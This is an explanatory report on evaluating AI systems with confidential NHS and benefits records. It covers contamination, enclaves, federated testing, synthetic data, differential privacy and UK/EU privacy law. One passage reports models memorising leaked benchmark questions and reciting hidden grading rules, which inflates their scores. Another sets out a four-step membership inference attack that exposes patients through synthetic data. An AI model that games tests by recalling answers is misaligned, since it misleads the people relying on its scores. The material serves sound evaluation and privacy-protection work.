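Keeping case files away from developers protects privacy and also helps keep test questions out of a model's training data. A model trained on the questions can score well by recalling the answers.

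In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 maths problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell back to roughly zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any maths. These models were tiny by current standards, but the same problem occurs in larger ones.

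*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check on four open-weight models, in which researchers gave each model a benchmark question and let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmark with their answers, and reproduced a typo. It recited 96% of one coding test. The researchers then marked every recited question wrong, which cut the model's average score over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

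Such reversals may be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 models and finds that leaks mostly raise scores without changing the ranking. A hospital can probably still use the scores to see which model is best, but inflated scores could mislead it about whether that model is good enough.

Confidential case files make good test questions because developers are unlikely to have trained on them. Published court judgments lack this advantage. If a public body sent its files to a developer that kept them, it could no longer trust those files to test the developer's next model.

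### Five arrangements

Public bodies have five main ways to bring a model and confidential records together:

| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | What a team can test | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model inside the TRE | The public body needs to trust only its own TRE | Any open-weight model that fits on the TRE's computers | GPUs and staff to run them |
| Vendor's packaged software inside the TRE | The vendor trusts the TRE not to copy its product | Mostly specialised products, such as software that reads scans | Staff time to install and run each product |
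| Closed model hosted under contract in the public body's cloud | The public body trusts the developer and the cloud company to keep their promises | Closed models whose developers offer this | Usage fees, legal work and security checks |
| Federated testing at several data holders | The developer trusts every site with its model, unless the model is encrypted | How performance differs between places | Setting up the same test at every site |
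| Secure enclave holding both model and records | Both sides trust the chip maker and the software in the enclave | In principle any closed model, but so far a small one | Special hardware, legal agreements and code review |

### Open-weight models are some months behind

The simplest arrangement is to run an open-weight model inside the TRE, and the Colorado trial and the NHS medication study both used open-weight models. But the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) measured the gap by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI,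 a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

The gap on confidential records may be larger. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaked questions could explain some of the difference. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a tune. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it included the range of notes allowed for each of the four voices, which appeared only in the hidden test that graded the task. The model mentioned such hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. If Kimi has also memorised parts of the tests behind Raschka's index, it is more than 93 days behind.

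A lag of a few months behind closed models matters little if an open-weight model does the job well enough. The public body can then deploy the exact model it tested, and no developer can change it without notice. But if the NHS plans to buy a closed model, testing a different model gives poor evidence of the mistakes the closed one would make.

### Running a vendor's software

Researchers ran the eight vendors' eye screening software offline, so the hospital didn't have to entrust the test images to the vendors. This arrangement did require the vendors to trust the researchers not to copy their products.

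NIST, the US standards agency, offers something similar in its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. Developers can volunteer their models for testing in a closed-off environment, on data the models have not seen. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety.

A public body could ask the developer of a leading LLM to take part on the same terms, but the developer would be handing over a much more valuable product. The model might also need far more GPUs than the TRE has.

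### Relying on a contract

A public body can also pay to use a closed model in its own part of a commercial cloud. The contract usually includes a promise of "zero data retention", meaning the provider keeps no copy of what the customer sends. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such promises have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. All three work at Google, which makes such promises.

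Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that customers get no evidence that the provider's software discards their data as promised. He cites a November 2026 report by the security company Dragos, which found privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for others. Some involved requests that customers had marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to such companies, then removed 125 services from its zero-retention list.

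A public body could check for leaks, although these failures don't show that a large developer would break a contract with a government. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. A hospital could do the same with an invented patient whose file contains a web address that appears nowhere else. A visit to that address would mean the file had leaked, though it could also leak without anyone visiting the address.

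### Sending the test to several hospitals

In federated testing, the model and the scoring software go to each organisation that holds records, and only the results come back. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, owns MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI this way. According to Trask and colleagues, the private data never leave the institution.

Suppose a system finds 95 of 100 medication problems at one hospital and 320 of 400 at another. Each hospital sends back only its two counts. The organisers can add these up to get an overall sensitivity of 415 ÷ 500 = 83%. Averaging the hospitals' rates of 95% and 80% would give 87.5%, which is too high because it gives the smaller hospital as much weight as the larger one.

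The separate rates are useful mainly because they show that the system works much worse at the second hospital. The organisers can't open the files to find out why, so clinicians there need to look at the errors. Both hospitals also need to define a medication problem in the same way, or the gap might come from differences in the reference answers.

Each hospital still gets a copy of the model, which a developer may not allow. To address this, MedPerf has also tried running encrypted medical imaging models inside a secure enclave in Google's cloud.

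A "decentralized" test can still expose confidential records. *DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing LLMs that keeps the reference answers on the test owner's server but sends the questions to the model. That is enough protection for an exam, but in a test on patient records, the questions include the patient's history, so the model's developer could receive it.

### How the double-blind pilot worked

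A secure enclave could let a developer and a public body test a model together without either seeing the other's secrets. The chip manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses this number to sign statements about the software it is running. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the computer's owner can't read it.

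Google announced a pilot of this approach in August 2026. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinates the two sides, called PySyft. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special control over it.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the result. Both sides check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they expect. If any fingerprint is wrong, they send nothing.
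3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions, through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Nothing runs until both sides approve.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them. The design calls for aggregate scores only.
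6. The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the key to its memory, which makes anything left there unreadable.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which checks whether a model helps with things like cyberattacks and violent crime. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. The pilot used a reserve of prompts that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

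OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an old public model and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential.

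The pilot did not follow the design completely. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's responses themselves, so full responses left the enclave along with the totals. This was reasonable because AVERI already had the prompts, but if the prompts contained patient records, the responses could repeat confidential details.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave shifts trust to the chip makers, which were Intel and NVIDIA in the pilot. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret number could fake its signature and pass off any software as the agreed one. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so outsiders can't check them. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection, so an evaluator who thinks that unlikely can have high confidence in the enclave.

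That argument is strongest when the cloud company has no stake in the test. In the pilot, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the statement about the software, so AVERI relied on Google to help prove that Google could not see the prompts.

AVERI also couldn't inspect some of Google's code, which ran without the promised limits on what it could do. The team judged that having Google rebuild the model's software from open-source parts would be too much work for a pilot. Outsiders could read the operating system's source code but could not rebuild it exactly to check that the enclave was running the same thing. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and plan to fix them.

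Enclaves can also fail in ordinary use. After Moore's test, OpenRouter cut off three companies, and Miller writes that one of them was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Three companies are too few to show that enclaves leak more than other systems, but buying an enclave service isn't enough to keep records confidential.

### What NHS or benefits data would require

The NHS would need much stronger evidence than the pilot provides, because a patient's medical history, unlike a safety prompt, can't be replaced if it leaks.

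Someone other than the developer should host the enclave and verify its software. A Google model, for example, could run on another company's cloud or on a machine in the TRE. The developer would also have to open all its code to inspection, or prove that the hidden parts cannot send anything out.

Clinicians have to read the responses to mark them, but they can't do that inside an enclave, which has no screen or keyboard. PySyft lets the two sides choose who receives the results, so the enclave could send the responses only to the TRE. Clinicians would mark them there, and the scores would go through the usual output check before anyone else, including the developer, saw them.

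The method also has to work for the models that public services want to buy. The pilot's model ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many GPUs, and the method would have to protect every GPU and the connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try a multi-GPU setup next. They say that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing required, and that legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. A public body would have to repeat some of that work for each developer.

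The NHS could rehearse the whole procedure with invented records before risking real ones. It could plant fake secrets in the files, as Moore did, and pay specialists to try to extract them, both by attacking the software and by tampering with the machine. If the specialists failed, the NHS could then try a few hundred pseudonymised records from a low-risk service.

Developers may make this easier. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing "private inference", in which customers can check what code an enclave is running before they send it encrypted prompts. A public body could use such a service for live cases and check that the software hasn't changed since the test. But the enclave would be on the provider's machines, so it still couldn't be used for records that must stay inside a TRE.

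## Can synthetic records replace real ones?

A tester could also keep confidential records from a model's developer by sending synthetic ones, which people make with rules or a model to resemble real records. Unlike questions written from published guidance, synthetic records imitate a service's own files. A synthetic GP record, for example, might list diagnoses and prescriptions in the usual codes for a patient who never existed. If AI systems made the same mistakes on synthetic records as on real ones, testers wouldn't need a secure enclave to test a closed model.

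### How to make a synthetic record

One way to make synthetic records is to write rules that generate them. Synthea, an open-source program, simulates patients' lives using rules about how illnesses start and progress and how doctors treat them. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, point out that Synthea produces structured codes but no narrative notes.

Another way to make synthetic records is to fit a statistical model to real ones. In the simplest kind, a program counts how often each value appears in each column, then draws each field independently at those frequencies. If 2% of hospital appointments are in geriatrics and 1% of patients are five years old, a million synthetic records will include about 200 five-year-olds in geriatrics. A Bayesian network avoids most such combinations because it also records how some fields depend on others, such as diagnosis on age.

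Neural generators learn patterns without anyone listing them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces records and a second learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to improve. A GAN called CTGAN produced a synthetic dataset on blood clots at a Birmingham NHS trust, according to the data catalogue Harmony.

LLMs can write the case notes that the other methods leave out. In *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction*, Gan, Barlow and colleagues (2026) took ten letters about epilepsy patients from King's College Hospital in London and removed the identifying details. They then had GPT-5 rewrite the letters thousands of times, each time with a new description of how often the patient had seizures, at a total cost of about £300.

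| Method | Relations between fields it keeps | Relations it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Those that someone wrote into the rules | All others, including local habits |
| Statistical model, each field drawn separately | None by design | All, such as age with diagnosis |
| Statistical model of linked fields | The strong ones its designers included | Weak links and rare combinations |
| Neural generator | Many common ones | Hard to predict, but often rare combinations |
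| LLM writing notes | Those in its instructions or typical of its training text | Many of the contradictions and omissions in real files |

### What British public bodies offer

NHS England's artificial data use the simplest statistical method. NHS Digital's *Artificial data pilot* offers three hospital datasets, each with a million rows in its full version. One program counts the values in each column of the real data and hides small counts. Staff review the counts before a second program draws the artificial records from them. Users can build and test code with these records, but not analyse them.

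ADR UK and its partners also focus on low-fidelity data, which copy a dataset's structure but not the relations between its fields. ADR UK's *Leading the way* gives the example of synthetic versions of Scotland's 2001 and 2011 censuses, which were made from metadata (descriptions of the data, such as lists of permitted codes).

Simulacrum, a synthetic version of England's cancer records, keeps more of the relations between patients' features. Its makers identify important relations, such as that between age and type of cancer, and count patients in groups that share those features. Every group contains at least 50 real patients, so records for rarer cancers may look unrealistic, according to Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method*. Breast cancer patients in Simulacrum are mostly women, as in the real data, but Simulacrum has more men with ovarian cancer than the real data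 does, according to NHS Digital's *Characteristics of the Simulacrum and how it can be used*. Researchers can write code on Simulacrum and ask staff to run it on the real records, much as OpenSAFELY's users do with dummy data.

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a government service that supplies GP records for research, goes furthest. CPRD says in *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* that researchers can use high-fidelity synthetic data instead of real records for AI research. CPRD (2020) released a high-fidelity set of 499,344 synthetic patients that covers risk factors for heart disease. Another set, on COVID-19 symptoms, has about 4.2 million synthetic patients, according to HDR UK's *CPRD COVID-19 Symptoms and Risk Factors Synthetic Dataset*. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the method behind CPRD's high-fidelity data in *Generating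 high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*.

Kasmire and Magder are more sceptical in *Not real*. They write that "general purpose, high-fidelity synthetic data sets are NOT A THING", because a dataset's makers choose which features to get right for a particular purpose. CPRD's datasets fit that description, since each covers one subject. The heart disease set could plausibly help test a heart risk score. It would be a poor test of medication reviews, which depend on everything a patient takes, and it has no letters for an LLM to read.

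### Debugging, practice and the final score

Synthetic records need very little realism if a team only wants to check that its test software works. They need the right column names, codes and gaps, so that the team can find errors, such as a crash on a missing date, before it enters the TRE. Raab, McCall and Cavin (2025), in *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data*, suggest small improvements that avoid absurd records. For example, if the generator draws survival time instead of date of death, no patient is diagnosed after death. A team testing an LLM should also include some very long files, like the longest in the NHS medication study.

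An open practice test needs more realism. Developers can download it, study their systems' mistakes and fix them before a confidential test. Park and colleagues built Synthetic Hospital for this purpose. It has 1,268 patients with notes, test results and scans in a simulated hospital record system. The team set each patient's diagnoses and findings before an LLM assembled the record, so the reference answers don't depend on what a busy doctor wrote down. With real charts, a tester often can't tell whether the model or the chart is wrong. The team keeps the answers for 268 patients private, and developers can get scores on them only through the team's scoring software.

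However, the patients come from exam questions for doctors. One 58-year-old man combines questions about three different men, so in 16 months he has a burst appendix with septic shock, a diabetic crisis and respiratory failure. A GP's patients rarely have so many emergencies so close together, and their files are messier. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their records don't simulate missing information, contradictions or mistakes.

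Ten doctors tried to tell five of the synthetic charts from five real ones, and were right only 53% of the time. But the team had first converted the real charts to the synthetic format and removed sections that appeared in only one kind of chart. In Gan and colleagues' study, where the letters had not been altered this way, two neurologists sorted 60 letters into real and synthetic, one with 98% accuracy and the other with 88%. They noticed that the synthetic letters were too tidy and read like American insurance documents.

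The scoring in Synthetic Hospital may be a bigger problem than the charts. Models scored between 0.39 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 for summarising a patient's history, while seven doctors averaged 0.05 on a small subset. The doctors probably wrote short summaries, and the score rewards listing every relevant finding. A developer who tuned a system on this task might make it write longer summaries than doctors want.

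The final score needs the most realism, because a public body will use that score to decide whether a system is safe enough and for whom.

### Checking a synthetic test against a real one

A tester can check whether synthetic cases can stand in for real ones by scoring several models on both sets and comparing the results. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of drone images, has a sensible procedure in which the tester fixes each model's version, instructions and settings beforehand and keeps unreadable answers in the count.

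The usual measure of whether two tests rank models alike is Spearman's rank correlation. If *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

A result of 1 means the rankings are identical. Suppose five models get these shares of cases right:

| Model | Real cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 97% |
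| B | 65% | 95% |
| C | 60% | 96% |
| D | 55% | 94% |
| E | 50% | 93% |

Only B and C change places, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Despite this high correlation, a hospital that saw only the synthetic scores would expect three errors in 100 cases from model A but get 30. The tester therefore also has to compare the error levels, separately for each group the service needs to protect.

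Five models is also a very small sample. If the synthetic scores were random, the correlation would still be 0.9 or higher about 4% of the time. With three models, random scores would produce a perfect match one time in six.

### The ranking can be right and the scores far too high

Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, found almost exactly this pattern. They tested seven LLMs on picking out facts, such as a tumour's position, from breast cancer reports. They used 864 synthetic cases and 90 real reports, in which experts had marked 6,651 facts. Both sets ranked the seven models in the same order. These are the best, the middle and the worst:

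| Model | Facts found in synthetic cases | Facts found in real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.7% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.2% | 61.8% |

The best model missed 2.2% of facts in the synthetic cases and 12.3% in the real reports. The synthetic cases also made the models look much more alike. Llama was 8 points worse than Gemini on the synthetic cases, which a hospital might accept, but 26 points worse on the real reports.

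The paper reports a gap of 11 to 32 points between synthetic and real results, but it compares two different measures. The synthetic score also gives credit for leaving a field blank when the text doesn't mention it. When both are measured by the share of facts found, the gap is 10 to 28 points. Some of this gap may come from differences in the task rather than a lack of realism, because the synthetic examples in the paper are short fragments with odd formatting, while the real facts came from full reports.

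*Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025) tested an LLM only on cancer records that other LLMs had written. The paper describes the model's high scores as an upper bound, because real records contain more shorthand, ambiguity and contradiction.

### Synthetic scores can also be too low

Gan and colleagues trained seven small models to read a letter and put the patient's seizure frequency into one of ten categories. One version of each model learned from real letters and another from synthetic ones. The average shares of letters in the right category were:

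| Training letters | Tested on real letters | Tested on synthetic letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,481 real | 77% | 51% |
| 1,548 synthetic | 75% | 74% |

Models trained on real letters and models trained on synthetic letters did about equally well on real letters. A tester who had only the synthetic letters would have concluded that training on real letters made the models much worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models trained on synthetic letters also learned to explain their answers. But it suggests that a synthetic test can favour products trained on similar synthetic text.

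Part of the fall from 77% to 51% is due to a different mix of cases. More than half the real letters gave no clear frequency, which was the easiest category to recognise. On a more balanced selection of real letters, the same models averaged 62%. The ranking also changed among models trained on real letters. Qwen 2.5 14B was fifth of seven on real letters and first on synthetic ones, and the rank correlation was only 0.57. The models' scores on real letters were so close that chance may explain some of the change in ranking.

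*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey of the field, calls training on synthetic data and testing on real data the most decisive evidence that synthetic data are useful. Gan and colleagues' letters pass that test, but they would still be a poor choice for the final evaluation of a finished product. A dataset's success in training is therefore weak evidence that it is suitable for such an evaluation.

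The letters are also flawed as a test because GPT-5 both wrote and checked them. It read each finished letter and inferred the seizure frequency, and the team discarded the letter if the answer was wrong. About 13% of the planned letters did not reach the final set, and complex descriptions failed most often. GPT-5 would score close to 100% on the remaining letters, however well it read real ones.

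### Results from other kinds of test

Studies of general question sets find similar problems. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had LLMs write new versions of two reading tests. The new questions were often valid but easier for models than the human-written ones. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that the result depended on which LLM wrote the questions. Llama 4 Maverick's questions ranked models much as human-written questions did, with a correlation of 0.92, but GPT-4.1 mini's were too easy.

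How closely synthetic tests agree with real ones can also depend on what is being compared. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) examined systems that look up documents before answering. Synthetic questions were a fairly good guide to the best search settings but an inconsistent guide to the best model, perhaps because they favoured GPT-4o, which had written them. *YourBench* (2025) reproduced a well-known exam's ranking of models perfectly when results were averaged over subjects, but the correlation for individual subjects was only about 0.3. The single-subject result is the relevant one for a public body that needs to know how a system handles one illness or one benefit.

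Synthetic medical images came closer to matching real ones in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026). A disease detector's main overall scores differed by 1 to 5 points between 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic ones. How well the synthetic images predicted results for a group of patients depended on the group's size. They were also a poor guide for choosing the score at which the detector should flag a patient. The best cut-off was 0.24 on real images and 0.09 on synthetic ones, so a hospital that used the synthetic cut-off would flag many more people.

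Having an LLM reword real notes is a possible compromise, but it can remove details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), reworded notes worked about as well as the originals for three prediction tasks, but scores for assigning detailed diagnosis codes fell by 4% to 10%. Rewording the notes in small pieces recovered most of the loss.

Each of these checks needed a test on real cases or human-written questions. A public body that uses synthetic records must therefore still arrange access to real ones, but it could need them less often. After a successful check, the body could screen new models on the synthetic set and test only the promising ones in a TRE.

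### How synthetic data can reveal a real person

A synthetic record describes nobody, but the dataset as a whole can still reveal whose records went into it. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, showed this with a membership inference attack. Their attacker sees only the published synthetic data, but also knows the target's record, the method the publisher used and 10,000 other records from the same population. The attack has four steps:

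1. Draw several sets of about 1,000 records from the 10,000 and train a generator on each.
2. Add the target's record to each set and train the generators again.
3. Produce synthetic data from every generator, and train a classifier to recognise which data came from generators that had seen the target.
4. Run the classifier on the published data.

For people picked at random from Texas hospital records, the attacker did little better than guessing. Patients with unusual records, such as extremely high bills, were much easier to find. In one version of the attack, the attacker was right more than 60% of the time for four of the five unusual patients, compared with 50% for guessing. For one patient, when the synthetic data came from CTGAN, the attacker was right more than 99% of the time.

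Drawing each column separately did not always protect privacy. In a second dataset, the attacker could detect one person's record in data made this way about 84% of the time. NHS England's artificial data use the same basic method, but with protections that Stadler and colleagues' version lacked. Staff hide small numbers and review the counts first, and one record has much less influence on a large national dataset than on 1,000 records.

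Raab and colleagues warn that even low-fidelity synthetic data can expose someone with a unique value in a single column, such as an exact income. They recommend rounding figures, capping extreme values and merging small categories. They also want synthetic data clearly labelled, because a reader who mistakes a false record for a real one can also harm someone.

### What differential privacy promises

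Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what a publisher releases. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except for one person's record, *M* the method that turns a dataset into synthetic records, and *S* any set of possible results. *M* satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every *S*:

P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

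Here P means probability, *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. No result can be more than *e*^ε times as likely with the person's record as without it. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a certainty of at most *e*^ε ÷ (1 + *e*^ε):

| Privacy parameter ε | Highest odds that the person is in the data | Highest certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52.5% |
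| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

A claim that a dataset is differentially private means little without the value of ε. If ε is 5, the guarantee still allows an attacker to become almost certain that a particular person's record was used to produce the data.

The software also has to implement the privacy guarantee correctly. Stadler and colleagues tested two published programs at a setting of 0.1, where an attacker should be right only slightly more than half the time. For two of the five unusual Texas patients, the attacker was right more than 95% of the time. The programs had taken the range of each column from the real data, so an extreme bill widened the range and exposed the patient. After the team corrected this, the guarantee held for most of the unusual patients.

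### Protection removes the rare cases first

Differential privacy hides the effect of any single record, so it can also obscure rare cases, which consist of only a few records. Publishers often achieve it by adding random noise to the counts behind the synthetic data. Suppose a publisher has a total privacy budget (ε) of 1 and divides it equally among 50 tables of counts. The standard method would then change each count by about 50 on average. That is about 0.25% of a count of 20,000 patients who take statins, but a count of eight patients who take lithium despite failing kidneys might become 0 or 60.

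Those eight patients are among those a mistake could harm most, and the synthetic data might leave them out. Simpler protections, such as Simulacrum's minimum group size of 50, have a similar effect. At any moment, the prescribing errors in the medication study would affect only about 14 people in a population of 10,000, which is below that minimum.

Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better balance of privacy and usefulness than older methods, such as grouping values and deleting unusual records. They add that nobody can predict which patterns a synthetic dataset will keep. By contrast, a tester who deletes the records of all patients over 100 knows which patients are missing from the data.

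### Why some consider the trade-off acceptable

Myles and her colleagues argue the opposite in *High-fidelity synthetic patient data applications and privacy considerations*. Myles directs CPRD, which distributes such data. They say a publisher can manage the risk by building protections into the generator and then checking whether anyone could identify a patient in its output. They also think synthetic data can add value beyond what real records provide.

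Some evidence supports using synthetic records. In Stadler and colleagues' experiment, ordinary patients were well protected, and the attacker needed the target's record and thousands of similar ones. Raab and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting synthetic records that matched a unique real person barely reduced the data's usefulness. Synthetic records are also quicker to get. HDR UK lists a wait of one to two months for CPRD's synthetic COVID-19 dataset, while researchers often wait much longer for real records.

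This is a good argument for using synthetic data to study common illnesses, teach, and build practice tests. It is weaker for a final safety test, because the data can be useful on average even if it leaves out the few patients an AI system is most likely to harm. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests in *Synthetic data* that the risk of attack may be lower if people use the data inside a TRE. A publisher could then keep more of the rare cases, but a team with access to a TRE can often test on the real records instead.

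## What does privacy law allow?

A team that tests an AI system on real records needs a lawful way to use them, even inside a TRE. No single law covers this in Britain, the EU or the US. The team has to work out whether the records are still personal data, which legal ground covers their use, whether anyone owes a duty of confidence, whether people may opt out, and whether the test counts as research.

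### Are coded records still personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's own version, the UK GDPR, cover only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. A GP record with a name on it is clearly personal data. Pseudonymised records are harder to classify, because the NHS body that replaced the names with codes may keep the key, while the testers never see it.

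The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the advisory company Deloitte, with codes in place of names, and people complained that they hadn't been told their comments would be shared. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data aren't necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. The law may not cover the data when they are held by a recipient who can't identify anyone. But the SRB still had to tell commenters which organisations would receive their comments, because that duty depends on what the SRB itself could identify when it collected them.

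The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. The ruling also guides interpretation of the GDPR because the two laws define personal data identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

The sample images that each vendor received in the eye screening study show how the ruling might work. The blood vessels in a retina form a pattern as distinctive as a fingerprint, but a vendor can't tell whose it is without another image of the same eye labelled with the patient's name. On the court's reasoning, the sample images might not be personal data for the vendor, but they would remain personal data for the hospital, which would have to tell patients who receives them.

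Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. *More or less personal…* (2025), a repost of an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the ruling as a clear departure from the regulators' long-held position that pseudonymised data are always personal. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, interprets it as confirming a "relative" approach, in which data may or may not be personal depending on who holds them. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) already accepts that the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

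Testers of LLMs should be cautious about relying on this ruling, because a full medical history can identify a patient even without a name. The ruling also doesn't help an NHS body or benefits agency that tests a system on its own files, because that organisation holds the key linking the records to people.

### What legal ground can a tester use?

Consent is rarely practical for a test on past cases. A team would have to contact thousands of people, some of whom have moved or died, and those who agreed might differ from those who didn't. The UK GDPR allows personal data to be used on other legal grounds, and a public body will usually rely on the one that covers its official tasks. For example, DWP's task of paying benefits correctly could cover a test of a system meant to help with that work.

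Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to data protection law took effect in February 2026, an organisation that decides how and why to use data can rely on a public task only if the task is its own. A company therefore can't rely on DWP's task to improve its own product. It could work under contract for DWP's purposes alone, or show that it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override.

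Using information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation requires an additional legal condition. The Data Protection Act 2018 has one for managing health services and another for research in the public interest. A third lets an organisation use these kinds of data to check whether it treats groups equally, as long as it doesn't use them to make decisions about particular people and stops using a person's data if they object in writing. So missing data, rather than the law, prevented DWP from testing its Universal Credit model by ethnicity. Criminal records need a separate condition, which matters for tests on bail files.

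### Sensitive data and bias in the EU

The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, usually their developers, use sensitive data to find and correct bias. An amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the change with the example of tools that score people's applications for public permits or licences. Bias in such a tool could shut whole groups out of a service even if the law doesn't class the tool as high-risk.

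Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, an organisation that uses sensitive data to correct bias must meet strict conditions. It has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access, and keep other parties from seeing them. It must also record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

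The evidence that synthetic records often lose the small groups a fairness test is about should help a tester meet the first condition. Amsterdam could use Article 4a to test a welfare model by ethnicity, but the ban on access by other parties means it couldn't pass the applicants' ethnicity to journalists under that article. It could run the journalists' tests itself and release only totals, as it did for Smart Check. Nationality, age and gender are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a test limited to those doesn't need Article 4a.

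An independent university is usually neither the provider nor the user of the system, so it would need another legal ground. The GDPR treats research as compatible with the purpose for which the data was first collected, if the researchers apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation. For health and other sensitive data, the research exception also needs a basis in EU or national law, so a test that is straightforward in one country may need a different legal basis in another.

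In a joint opinion released on 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection regulators recommended a narrower rule on bias. They wanted such uses to be strictly necessary and clearly defined, according to the National Law Review, and limited to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", according to a summary on Mondaq. The final text requires strict necessity and lists the harms that count, including discrimination and damage to health or fundamental rights. It doesn't set a threshold for how serious the risk must be, so a regulator and a developer could still disagree about whether a small gap between groups counts. The article also doesn't require organisations to test for bias.

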